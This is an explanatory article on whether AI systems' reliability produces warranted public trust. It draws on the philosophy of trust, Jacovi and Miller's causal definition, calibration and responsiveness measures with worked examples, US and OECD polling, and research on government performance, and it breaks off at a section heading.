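# Does Demonstrated Trustworthiness in AI Systems Produce Warranted Public Trust?

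## What warranted public trust is

Public trust in artificial intelligence is the public's willingness to depend on AI systems, which most people cannot inspect. Governments and companies want this trust because an AI system brings no benefit if nobody uses it. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it, drawing heavily on older research on trust between people and trust in governments.

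Whether public trust in an AI system is warranted depends on why people trust it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans, and a new version misses one tumour in fifty, where the old one missed one in ten. If patients trust the new version more, their added trust is warranted if the lower error rate is the reason, but not if they would have trusted it more anyway because the hospital redesigned its screens or a minister they like praised it.

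Reliability is how often a system does what people rely on it to do, in the conditions in which they use it. For the scan reader, that means how often it finds tumours in this hospital's patients, which may differ from the rate in the maker's tests. Trustworthiness is reliability plus whatever else makes trust deserved, such as honesty and regard for the interests of those who depend on the system. If the scan reader found every tumour while its maker sold the scans to insurers, it would be reliable but not trustworthy. Trust is a willingness to depend on a system or institution because one expects it to act well. Reliance is using or depending on something, with or without trust. A patient with no other hospital in reach relies on the scan reader even if she doesn't trust it.

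### Trust and mere reliance

Much of the philosophical debate about the last two terms goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying, now with suspicion. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. The customers have lost confidence in other people's good will, though they may still count on fear of the new security guards to deter a poisoner.

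Trust and reliance also fail differently. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no reason to feel let down. Trust, in Baier's words, can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most later writers focused on betrayal and overlooked being let down. Being let down is probably the more useful idea for AI, since a patient whose tumour the system missed may well feel let down by the hospital without thinking that anybody betrayed her.

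The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* summarizes objections to defining trust by reliance on another person's good will: people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her.

Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, defines trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that one person trusts another when the two have an ongoing relationship and the first is quite sure that the second values it enough to want it to continue. The second person then has a selfish reason to count the first person's interests among her own. Hardin points out that nobody can have many relationships like that, so for most dealings people need substitutes, such as a neighbour's word that a plumber is good or a professional body's test of competence. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes his conclusion that trust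 in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies.

By that standard the public could hardly trust an AI company either, which is a good reason to use the looser definition above, where expecting good conduct is enough, whatever the motive. Hardin's idea still helps explain why a company might deserve trust. A firm that depends on returning customers has reason to serve the interests they can check, but less reason to serve the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection to this idea with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves every interest they can check, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A developer that answers questions well but quietly sells the conversations would be in much the same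 position.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. She calls the wish for more trust in general "a stupid aim", since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. Placing trust well requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter because they forget.

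The phrase "in the matter at hand" is important because trust depends on the task. O'Neill thinks sensible people would reply "To do what?" if asked whether they trust primary school teachers. She would trust one teacher she knows to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Trust in AI also varies by task. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but more were willing to trust it in healthcare than in managing staff. A single figure for "trust in AI" averages over jobs that people judge separately.

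### The causal definition and its test

O'Neill's aim requires a way to tell well-placed trust from lucky trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues, 2020) offers one. In the paper, a "contract" is anything a person expects of a system, written down or not, such as that it gives correct answers, keeps data private or does not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system to the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means it must be possible in theory to change her trust by changing the system's capability.

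The paper's example is a visual interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so someone who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right. But her trust would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change, so it was unwarranted all along. To show the practical danger, the paper cites a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

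Under this definition, researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, altering the system's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. They can alter it by handicapping the system, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Suppose 80 of 100 radiologists in a simulated clinic are willing to act on the scan reader's verdicts, and experimenters then degrade the reader so that it misses three times as many tumours. If 40 are still willing after a month of cases, a good part of the trust depended on performance. If 78 are still willing, almost all of it depended on something other than performance.

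The test requires something to be at stake, because Jacovi and Miller hold that there is no trust without perceived risk. An experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures nothing of interest. Trust should also rise and fall with trustworthiness, though their wording does not quite require this. Finally, people must be able to learn of changes in trustworthiness. The radiologists see many cases, whereas a patient may encounter the system only once. If her trust does not change after an upgrade, she may be indifferent to reliability or may not have heard about the upgrade.

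Jacovi and Miller distinguish two ways in which trustworthiness can produce trust. A person can follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Or she can judge the system by its results, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Most people don't know what good reasoning about a chest scan looks like, so they can't judge the system's reasoning, however clearly it is explained. Everett and colleagues also describe the evidence on whether interpretable systems earn more trust as mixed. Most people therefore have to rely on results, which they usually learn about through experts and published tests. This is essentially trust in the evaluation, and it is only as good as the match between the test cases and future cases.

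Researchers cannot secretly make a deployed system less reliable to see how the public responds. Instead, they have to compare levels of trust and reliability, and ask how close trust is to reliability (calibration), how much trust differs between better and worse systems (resolution), and how much trust changes when reliability changes (responsiveness).

### When trust and trustworthiness do not match

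People may trust a system or not, and it may deserve trust or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | A route planner finds good routes and drivers follow it | A chatbot gives fluent, faulty legal answers and a tenant acts on them |
| People do not trust it | A scan reader finds tumours that doctors miss and the doctors ignore it | A credit-scoring model misjudges some groups of applicants and a loan officer sets it aside |

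Some evidence supports the tenant's case. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with simulated legal cases, which found that ChatGPT often leads laypeople to trust it too much. Experiments that Everett and colleagues review found harmful over-trust in risky financial decisions and in telling enemy combatants from civilians. The harm of distrusting a trustworthy system is easier to overlook because it consists of things that fail to happen. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) notes that rejecting a safe system forgoes its benefits and in medicine can itself injure people, as when the doctors who ignore a good scan reader send patients home with tumours.

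The loan officer's distrust, by contrast, is a success. Jacovi and Miller argue that warranted distrust makes an imperfect system usable. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, as it would be by guessing. If an explanation shows that the model does well on one kind of case and badly on another, a user can follow it on the first kind and ignore it on the second, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

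The table does not show what causes a person's trust. A driver who follows the route planner only because she likes the brand belongs in the first cell, and nothing goes wrong for her until the planner gets worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call her trust "well-grounded" because the planner is trustworthy. Under the stricter causal definition, her trust is unwarranted. The stricter standard seems right for AI because developers keep replacing the model behind a familiar name, and trust that was correct about last year's version may be wrong about this year's.

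Everett and colleagues organise the psychology of trust in AI under six principles, nearly all of which give reasons to expect mismatches between trust and trustworthiness. People infer trustworthiness from limited cues, so engineers cannot program trust into a system, even a safe one. Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are also separate. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Trust depends on morality as well as performance, and many people reject autonomous weapons however efficient they might be. Trust also varies with the system, the person and what the person stands to gain. For example, people are less inclined to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when it favours them.

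Trust in AI varies widely between people. One systematic review put average trust at 47.39 out of 100 in Spain and 79.80 in Malaysia, but AI is probably not that much more reliable in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that some of the gap may come from who answered and how they use rating scales. If even half of the gap reflects a real difference in trust, then culture and experience can change trust substantially without any difference in reliability.

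### Can people trust a machine at all?

If trust means counting on good will, and a machine has none, then perhaps people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues quote a philosopher who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Another version of the objection is based on commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A man who has come to count on a colleague to bring lunch merely relies on her if she has made no commitment to bring it. Once they have discussed tomorrow's lunch as a plan, he may fairly expect an apology if she arrives without it. Chairs make no commitments, and neural networks probably don't either.

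Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about the concept of trust, it is a separate question whether people treat AI as something they can trust, and evidence indicates that they do. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Jacovi and Miller likewise argue that people attribute intentions to AI, so "reliance" misdescribes their attitude. These arguments give psychologists reason to study trust in AI, but they do not show that trust is an appropriate attitude toward it, since people also treat simple machines as if they had intentions.

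A better answer starts from who makes the commitment. Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. The commitments about the scan reader come from its maker and the hospital, and a patient can hold them to those commitments. Critics fear that talk of trust shifts blame from companies onto machines. It need not do so if trust rests on these commitments, but the fear has some support. In a simulated drone-strike task, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them.

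Jacovi and Miller class trust in a system that comes from trust in its developer as trust between people, by proxy, and think that the question of whether such trust is warranted has no clear meaning. A capable and well-meaning person may catch a cold and fail to do what she promised, and it is hard to say whether that makes her untrustworthy. Public trust nearly always includes trust in the company or agency behind the system, so applying their definition to it extends the definition beyond their own use. The extension seems defensible because an institution acts thousands of times, so a single lapse matters little and one can ask whether trust in the institution would fall if its overall conduct got worse.

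### The case against aiming at trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that research on AI-assisted decisions has held back bidirectional alignment by aiming mainly at well-calibrated trust. Bidirectional alignment means fitting AI systems to people and also helping people adapt to and steer the systems. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures her head. The tool was right about the distance, but that is little evidence that she decided well, since she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

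Their argument is roughly as follows. Whether to follow the tool is a decision about how to decide, and delegating to an adviser is only one way to decide; people also use rules, routines and small steps. Calibrating trust helps only with delegating. It also assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's output was correct, that the standard for correctness does not change, and that the goals and options are already settled. Decision theorists call such a problem a small world. In a large world, nobody knows or could know all the possible states and consequences, and talking to the AI may change what the person wants. Help is then most useful in choosing a strategy or working out what the goals are, and a study that counts how often users accept recommendations will not measure that help.

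The opposing view is that calibration only needs firmer mathematics. A framework by Guo and colleagues, which Benk and Sokol discuss, takes the payoffs as known, assumes that users update their beliefs rationally, and compares their actual reliance with the best possible. Hullman and colleagues go further and would treat studies without such a framework as mainly descriptive, unable to support rigorous claims about how people ought to decide. Benk and Sokol answer with their original point, that these methods work only once the decision problem is settled.

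They are right about that, but for public trust the argument mostly narrows the question. A hospital can count the tumours an AI misses, so it makes sense to ask whether people's trust matches its error rate. There is no error rate for a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a marriage. Benk and Sokol claim only that researchers apply calibration well outside the problems it suits, not that trust is irrelevant. Even where calibration is suitable, it does not settle whether to use the AI. Everett and colleagues point out that if an AI could teach and grade as well as a human teacher, and parents trusted it exactly as much as it deserved, it would not follow that schools should use it in place of teachers.

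### What public trust might follow

Research on trust in government has produced four rival accounts of what the public responds to, and each has a counterpart for AI. The first is that people trust an institution more when it performs better. The second is that people trust whatever their own party runs or endorses. The third is that a few conspicuous failures affect trust more than a long ordinary record does. The fourth is that people trust those who treat them fairly and explain their decisions, even when the outcome goes against them.

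Only the first gives developers much reason to expect that improving a system will earn more trust. The last is not simply a rival, though, because Mehrotra and colleagues list transparency and accountability beside effectiveness as things that make a public institution trustworthy. If a hospital starts telling a patient when a machine has read her scan, she may have good reason to trust the hospital more, even if the machine misses as many tumours as before.

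## How to measure whether trust follows reliability

To find out whether public trust in AI follows reliability, a researcher needs to know how often each system does its job and how much people trust it to do that job. Calibration, resolution and responsiveness are three ways to compare the two.

The ideas of calibration and resolution come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. In one of its cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Both groups were badly calibrated, since the crew trusted their machine too much and the mill operators trusted theirs too little. Resolution is poor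 when large differences in what machines can do produce only small differences in trust. Responsiveness is close to what Lee and See call temporal specificity, or how closely trust follows changes in a machine's capability.

### Three formulas and a worked example

Suppose researchers record reliability as the percentage of cases a system gets right, and trust as the percentage people expect it to get right. Simple versions of the three measures are then:

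- Calibration error = the average gap between trust and reliability, whether trust is too high or too low
- Resolution = (trust in the better system − trust in the worse one) ÷ (reliability of the better system − reliability of the worse one)
- Responsiveness = change in trust in a system ÷ change in its reliability

Ideal trust has a calibration error of 0, a resolution of 1 and a responsiveness of 1. With more than two systems, resolution is the slope of the line that best fits trust against reliability.

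Take two systems, A and B, that are right 95% and 70% of the time.

| | Trust in A (right 95%) | Trust in B (right 70%) | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 22.5 | 0 |
| After a publicity campaign for AI | 82.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| If people can tell A from B but are wary of both | 75 | 50 | 20 | 1 |

At the start, trust is 35 points too low for A and 10 too low for B, an average error of 22.5. The campaign cuts the average error almost in half, but people still can't tell the systems apart, and they now trust B 12.5 points more than its reliability warrants. In the third case, the error is larger than after the campaign, but the difference in trust between the systems matches the difference in reliability, which is 25 points.

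The average squared error is always the sum of two parts. The first is the square of the gap between average trust and average reliability, and the second depends only on how well differences in trust match differences in reliability. At the start, the parts are about 506 and 156. The publicity campaign reduces the first to zero but leaves the second at 156, because a message that raises trust in everything equally cannot change the differences in trust. In the third case, the parts are 400 and zero.

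Whether calibration or resolution matters more depends on the choice people face. Someone choosing between A and B after the campaign has no reason to prefer either, and if she picks at random she gets a right answer 82.5% of the time. In the third case she picks A and gets a right answer 95% of the time. But if she could also ask a human expert who is right 80% of the time, her trust of 75 in A and 50 in B would lead her to choose the expert, even though A is more accurate. Resolution helps people choose between AI systems, but deciding whether to use AI at all also requires good calibration.

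The average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a system is right 80% of the time, and half the public expects 100% and the other half 60%, the average expectation is correct, but everyone is off by 20 points. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust in a system as calibrated only when it is calibrated for every user and every situation of use. Researchers should therefore calculate how far off each person is before averaging.

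Measuring responsiveness also requires a comparison. Suppose an upgrade raises B's reliability from 70% to 90%, and trust in B rises from 50 to 60. Responsiveness appears to be 0.5. But if trust in A rose by 4 points over the same months without any change in A, some of the rise in B was probably a general change of mood. Subtracting those 4 points leaves a 6-point rise in trust for a 20-point rise in reliability, or 0.3. Calculating responsiveness separately for improvements and declines is also useful, because some of the studies that Liebherr and colleagues review found that trust fell more after a decline than it rose after an equal improvement.

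Of the three measures, responsiveness comes closest to the causal test of warranted trust. Resolution can be perfect even if people trust the more reliable system only because it costs more or has a famous brand. That explanation is much weaker if trust falls when the system gets worse but its price and brand stay the same.

### What the question is about

Pollsters rarely ask people how often they expect an AI system to be right. They ask whether people trust a tool to do a task, trust the companies that make or use it, trust the government to regulate it, or expect AI to be good for society. Only the first question is mainly about reliability. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in a machine: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Answers about companies and regulators depend heavily on purpose, and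 people can learn little about purpose from a lower error rate.

Polls suggest that the public distinguishes between tasks. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens to compare AI with professionals on 22 tasks. For translating languages, 47% rated AI better and 19% rated it worse. The figures were 34% and 24% for creating software, 22% and 38% for diagnosing medical conditions, and 10% and 58% for making complex ethical decisions. To measure resolution from these ratings, researchers would need test scores for AI and for professionals on each task. Such tests exist for translation and diagnosis. People disagree about the right answers to complex ethical decisions, so there is no reliability figure to compare trust with.

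People can come to think better of AI's performance on specific tasks while trusting the businesses that use it less. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that since 2023 the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people has fallen by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people, not better. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

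The two sets of figures cover different periods, which weakens the comparison. Trust in businesses is still somewhat higher than it was in 2023, so over the full three years it rose along with the ratings of AI's abilities. The figures on harm are better evidence, because people came to think AI more capable over those years while the share of Americans who thought it did more harm than good barely changed, from 40% in 2023 to 39% now.

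The wording of the business question helps explain this. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) words it as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" A person who thinks AI works very well could still answer "not at all" because she expects her employer to replace her with it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, found that people who feel they know more about AI are both more likely to trust its information and more worried about it. Among those who said they knew "a great deal", 25% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 50% were very concerned about AI. Among those who said "hardly anything", the figures were 12% and 31%. Knowledge here is self-reported, and some people surely overrate theirs. Still, a single scale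 from trust to distrust could not easily describe this combination.

Pew Research Center data show a similar pattern. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, and 16% expected it to be good. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. The share with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly stayed at 59%, but only because Republicans and Democrats had moved in opposite directions.

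Questions about the pace of AI development have even less to do with reliability. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone may give that answer because the systems are improving quickly.

### How wording moves the answer

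Pollsters get widely different results even when they ask about nearly the same thing. The four results below all come from the United States between November 2025 and April 2026. The first is from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the second is from a poll YouGov (2026) carried out with *The Economist*.

| Pollster and date | What people rated | Answers counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
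| NORC, November 2025 | Information provided by AI | "A lot" or "some" | 50% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI in general | "A fair amount" or more | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Information generated by AI | "Most" or "almost all of the time" | 21% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI's ability to provide accurate information | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 47% |

Most of the difference between NORC's 50% and Quinnipiac's 21% probably comes from which answers the pollsters counted as trust. NORC included respondents who had "some" trust, and only 5% had "a lot". If Quinnipiac had also counted the 49% who trust AI's information "some of the time", its figure would have been 70%.

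None of these percentages can go into the formula for calibration error, because "50% trust AI" is the share of people who gave a certain answer, not the success rate they expect. A person who correctly believes that a chatbot is right nine times in ten may say she trusts it "a lot" for a recipe and "not much" for a drug dose. Quinnipiac came closest to measuring an expected success rate by asking how much of the time people trust AI, but one person may say "some of the time" and another "most of the time" when they expect the same rate.

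*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on Our World in Data, compares five recent US surveys of attitudes to AI in general. It includes only surveys that recruit people at random, not those that rely on volunteers, which can be badly wrong. One volunteer poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov also uses a volunteer panel, which is a reason to give its figures less weight.

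Roser found that a middle option makes a large difference. In Pew's survey, which offered one, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked about AI in people's daily lives without a middle option, and 34% expected more good than harm, while 55% expected more harm. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Pew's trend also suggests a real change, because in 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

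In smaller groups, the answers a survey offers can even reverse the result. NORC found that 66% of people who use AI daily expect it to make society better and 31% expect it to make society worse. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact a few months later and also offered "equal" as an answer. Among its heavy users, 38% chose "equal", 34% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. The two centres may define frequent use differently, but the middle option very likely explains much of the disagreement.

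So a single poll is weak evidence of how much people trust AI. Changes over time in polls with the same wording are more informative, as are differences between tasks within one poll.

### Government AI outside the United States

The widest recent evidence from other countries concerns government use of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed representative samples in 33 member countries, most of them in autumn 2025, according to its foreword to the results. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers a new question about six things government agencies might achieve with AI.

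| Expected result of government AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more confident that government AI would work than that it would treat them properly, and the order was much the same across countries and social groups. But the differences are modest, and 35% of people had no confidence in any of the six. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. The OECD warns against treating the answers as informed and settled opinions, since many people may have answered from a general impression of AI, taken from the news or from their view of government.

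More than 40% of people in Estonia, Norway, Ireland, the United Kingdom and a few other countries had no confidence in any of the six results, while people in Korea and Switzerland were more hopeful. Estonia is known for putting nearly all its public services online, so if a good record with digital government led people to trust government AI, one would expect to see that trust there. But one country is weak evidence, and the survey asked about future uses, which have no record yet.

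People who trust their national government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not generally more optimistic about AI than countries with low trust. This suggests that trust in government is not the only factor. Among the opinions the OECD tested, confidence that the government will regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the best predictor of optimism, which suggests that people judge government AI largely by who will control it. This is only a correlation, though, and people who give a high rating on one survey question often do the same on the next.

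The best-known worldwide figure is more positive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos polls in which the share of people who think the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. American attitudes were also improving in Gallup's surveys at that time, before becoming less positive in 2026, so the figure does not show that attitudes in the rest of the world have moved differently.

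### Is low trust a mistake?

Developers and officials often treat low trust in AI as a misunderstanding that information would correct. The polls lend this view some support. In NORC's survey, 61% of people with a university degree had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. In the OECD's survey, about three in ten of those who could explain AI to someone else were very optimistic about its use in government, compared with one in ten of those who did not know the term. Perhaps people who know less about AI would trust it more if they learned more.

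Quinnipiac's results count against this, because the respondents who claimed to know the most were also the most worried. The argument also depends on low trust being a judgement about how well the systems work. One way to check this is to consider whether people would still worry if the systems worked perfectly.

Greater reliability would not ease the worry about jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. A system that makes no mistakes can replace more workers than one that needs constant checking, so better performance is bad news for someone who fears losing her job. Such people may be following reliability closely and trusting AI less because of it. Their forecast could still be wrong, but economists would need employment figures to show that, because a lower error rate is no evidence against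 it.

The public also has concerns about data and corporate power. In Pew's survey, 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and a chatbot that answers every question correctly could still pass on what people tell it. Quinnipiac found that 76% think businesses are not open enough about their use of AI. These doubts are about honesty and regard for other people's interests, which are part of trustworthiness but not of reliability, so a company doesn't address them by making its model more accurate.

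Some distrust does seem mistaken, and one of Quinnipiac's questions comes close to isolating it. The pollsters asked people whether they would prefer to rely on an AI tool, a human, or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% chose both, 14% the human alone, and 3% the AI alone. Choosing both doesn't necessarily show distrust of AI, though a computer scientist at Quinnipiac interprets it that way. Respondents were told that the AI beats a human, not that it beats the two together, and a patient may reasonably hope that a doctor will catch some of the AI's errors or at least answer for them. The 14% are stronger evidence of mistaken distrust, because they chose the less accurate reader after being told which one it was. Some may have had reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as privacy, but a better error rate would probably not change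 the others' minds.

So low trust in AI is partly mistaken and partly justified, and a general question about trust cannot separate the two. A question that specifies how reliable the system is, as Quinnipiac's does, comes much closer to separating them.

### Monthly swings and the gap between use and trust

Short-term changes in opinion can look like trust responding to reliability. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that AI's net favourability (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) rose from −9 in September 2026 to +1 in October. The firm described this as growing favourability.

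An apparent shift in opinion may be due to chance or to the choice of starting month. Quinnipiac's poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points on each percentage. If Navigator's polls were about as precise, random differences between two samples could shift net favourability by up to about nine points, so a ten-point shift is barely distinguishable from no change. Among men aged 55 and over, net favourability was +10 in December 2025, −10 in September and +12 in October. Their opinion of AI therefore rose by 22 points from September to October, but by only 2 points from December to October. The September figure may reflect a temporary dip or an odd sample.

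Even if the swing was real, nothing suggests that AI systems became much more reliable in those few weeks. But the news did change in September, when several leaders of AI companies called for slower development amid new warnings about its dangers, and a White House summit with technology companies followed. To count a change in trust as responsiveness, a researcher has to show that reliability changed first and that people could have noticed.

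Usage figures record how much people rely on AI, but they don't measure trust, because people also rely on things they don't trust. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who trust its information most or almost all of the time remained at about 21%. One of the university's analysts called this a striking contradiction, but it is one only if people use AI in ways that require trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right some of the time relies on it about as much as she should if she asks it for a list of ideas and checks the ones she likes.

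Lee and See warned against inferring trust from behaviour. Operators may trust a machine but leave it off because they have no time to set it up, or because using it would take more effort than it saves. Some people who don't trust AI use it anyway because an employer expects them to. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide, without human checking, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. In Navigator's October survey, 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it.

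Individuals who use AI more tend to trust it more. NORC found that 80% of daily users have at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never use it, and concluded that familiarity appears to build confidence. The effect could equally run the other way, since people who distrust AI have less reason to start using it. If use alone built a lot of trust, the rapid growth in use should have raised trust across the population, but trust did not rise in Quinnipiac's figures.

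### A survey that would measure it

A hospital with an AI system that reads scans could avoid most of these problems when it surveys patients. It would name the system and the task, and measure trust on the same scale as reliability by asking, "Out of 100 scans that show a tumour, in how many do you think this system would find it?" It would then ask the same about an experienced radiologist, because patients usually care which of them does better. It would also ask whether patients would be willing to have the system read their own scans, since they may expect it to do well and still not want to depend on it. It would ask separately about the system's maker, the regulator and the use of patients' data, so that doubts about these do not lower their estimates of the system's reliability.

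To measure responsiveness, the hospital would repeat the questions in the same words after an upgrade and compare the results with those of a similar hospital that kept its old system. It would also ask patients what they had heard about the upgrade. If trust does not rise among those who knew of the improvement, their trust does not depend on reliability. If hardly any patients knew, the hospital cannot tell whether their trust depends on reliability.

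Such a survey has to be large. If the upgrade raises the share of tumours found from 90% to 98%, it cuts missed tumours by four-fifths, but fully responsive trust would rise by only 8 points. Suppose individual answers typically vary by about 25 points around the average. A hospital that questions 1,000 patients before the upgrade and 1,000 after it can then measure the change in average trust to within about 2 points, and so responsiveness to within about 0.27. That is precise enough to distinguish full responsiveness from none, but not 0.3 from 0.5. Comparing with a second hospital, which has its own sampling error, widens the margin to nearly 0.4 unless both hospitals question more patients.

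## Does better performance raise trust? The evidence from government

The performance–trust link is the claimed effect of an institution's results on public trust in it. Governments that reform their services often hope to earn trust, and political scientists have spent decades studying whether better services raise it. AI has no comparable record, so this research is the best available guide to whether people will trust AI systems more as the systems become more reliable.

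### From results to trust

Suppose a passport office cuts the usual wait from eight weeks to three. This can raise trust in the government only if people notice the shorter wait, become more satisfied because of it, and give the government credit. Other improvements in government performance depend on the same steps to raise trust.

Many people don't notice when a public service improves because they haven't used it recently. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) reports that in the 2025 wave of its trust survey, 68% of people who had recently used administrative services, such as those for passports and benefits, were satisfied with them, compared with 61% of people who had not. For education, the figures were 60% and 51%. People without recent contact must be judging services by something else, such as old experiences, the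 news or their general opinion of the state. Part of the gap may also come from differences between people who use a service and people who don't.

People can also give credit or blame to the wrong source. Someone whose passport arrives early may thank the clerk or the new software and think no better of the ministers in charge. During a recession that began abroad, the same person may blame ministers for something they could hardly have prevented.

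The link between perceived results and satisfaction is less obvious. Researchers often explain it with the expectancy-disconfirmation model, borrowed from studies of consumers. In its simplest form, satisfaction equals the perceived result minus the expected result. If a passport office delivers 70% of passports on time and people expected 60%, satisfaction is +10. Suppose the minister then promises that, under a new system, hardly anyone will wait too long. The office improves to 85%, but people now expect 95%, so satisfaction falls to −10.

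In a milder version of the model, satisfaction depends half on performance itself and half on the gap between performance and expectations. Satisfaction then falls only from 40 to 37.5. With these weights, it falls whenever expectations rise by more than twice as much as performance.

The model implies that an office that keeps delivering 85% will eventually get little credit for it, because people get used to good service. It also implies that an office can raise satisfaction by promising less, without improving anything. Trust gained this way would be unwarranted.

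### The problem of reverse causation

People who trust the government tend to rate its services well, but that doesn't show that good services made them trust it. Steven Van de Walle and Geert Bouckaert wrote in 2003 that performance surely has some effect on trust, but that existing trust may also affect how people perceive performance. If two people each wait three weeks for a passport, the one who trusts the government might think that was quick, while the other thinks it was slow. A survey of many such people would find that satisfaction and trust are correlated, even if a shorter wait wouldn't change anyone's trust.

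In *The Great Recession, Government Performance, and Citizen Trust*, Yunsoo Lee (2018) quotes Van de Walle and Bouckaert and describes another way trust could come first. A government that people trust can take risks and try new methods because the public will forgive some mistakes, while a distrusted government avoids risks and may perform worse as a result. Trust would then cause a real difference in performance.

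Researchers can remove the first difficulty by measuring performance without asking the people whose trust they are studying, for example with unemployment figures or delivery times. This does not remove the second difficulty or rule out the possibility that something else, such as national wealth, raises both performance and trust.

### What the correlations show

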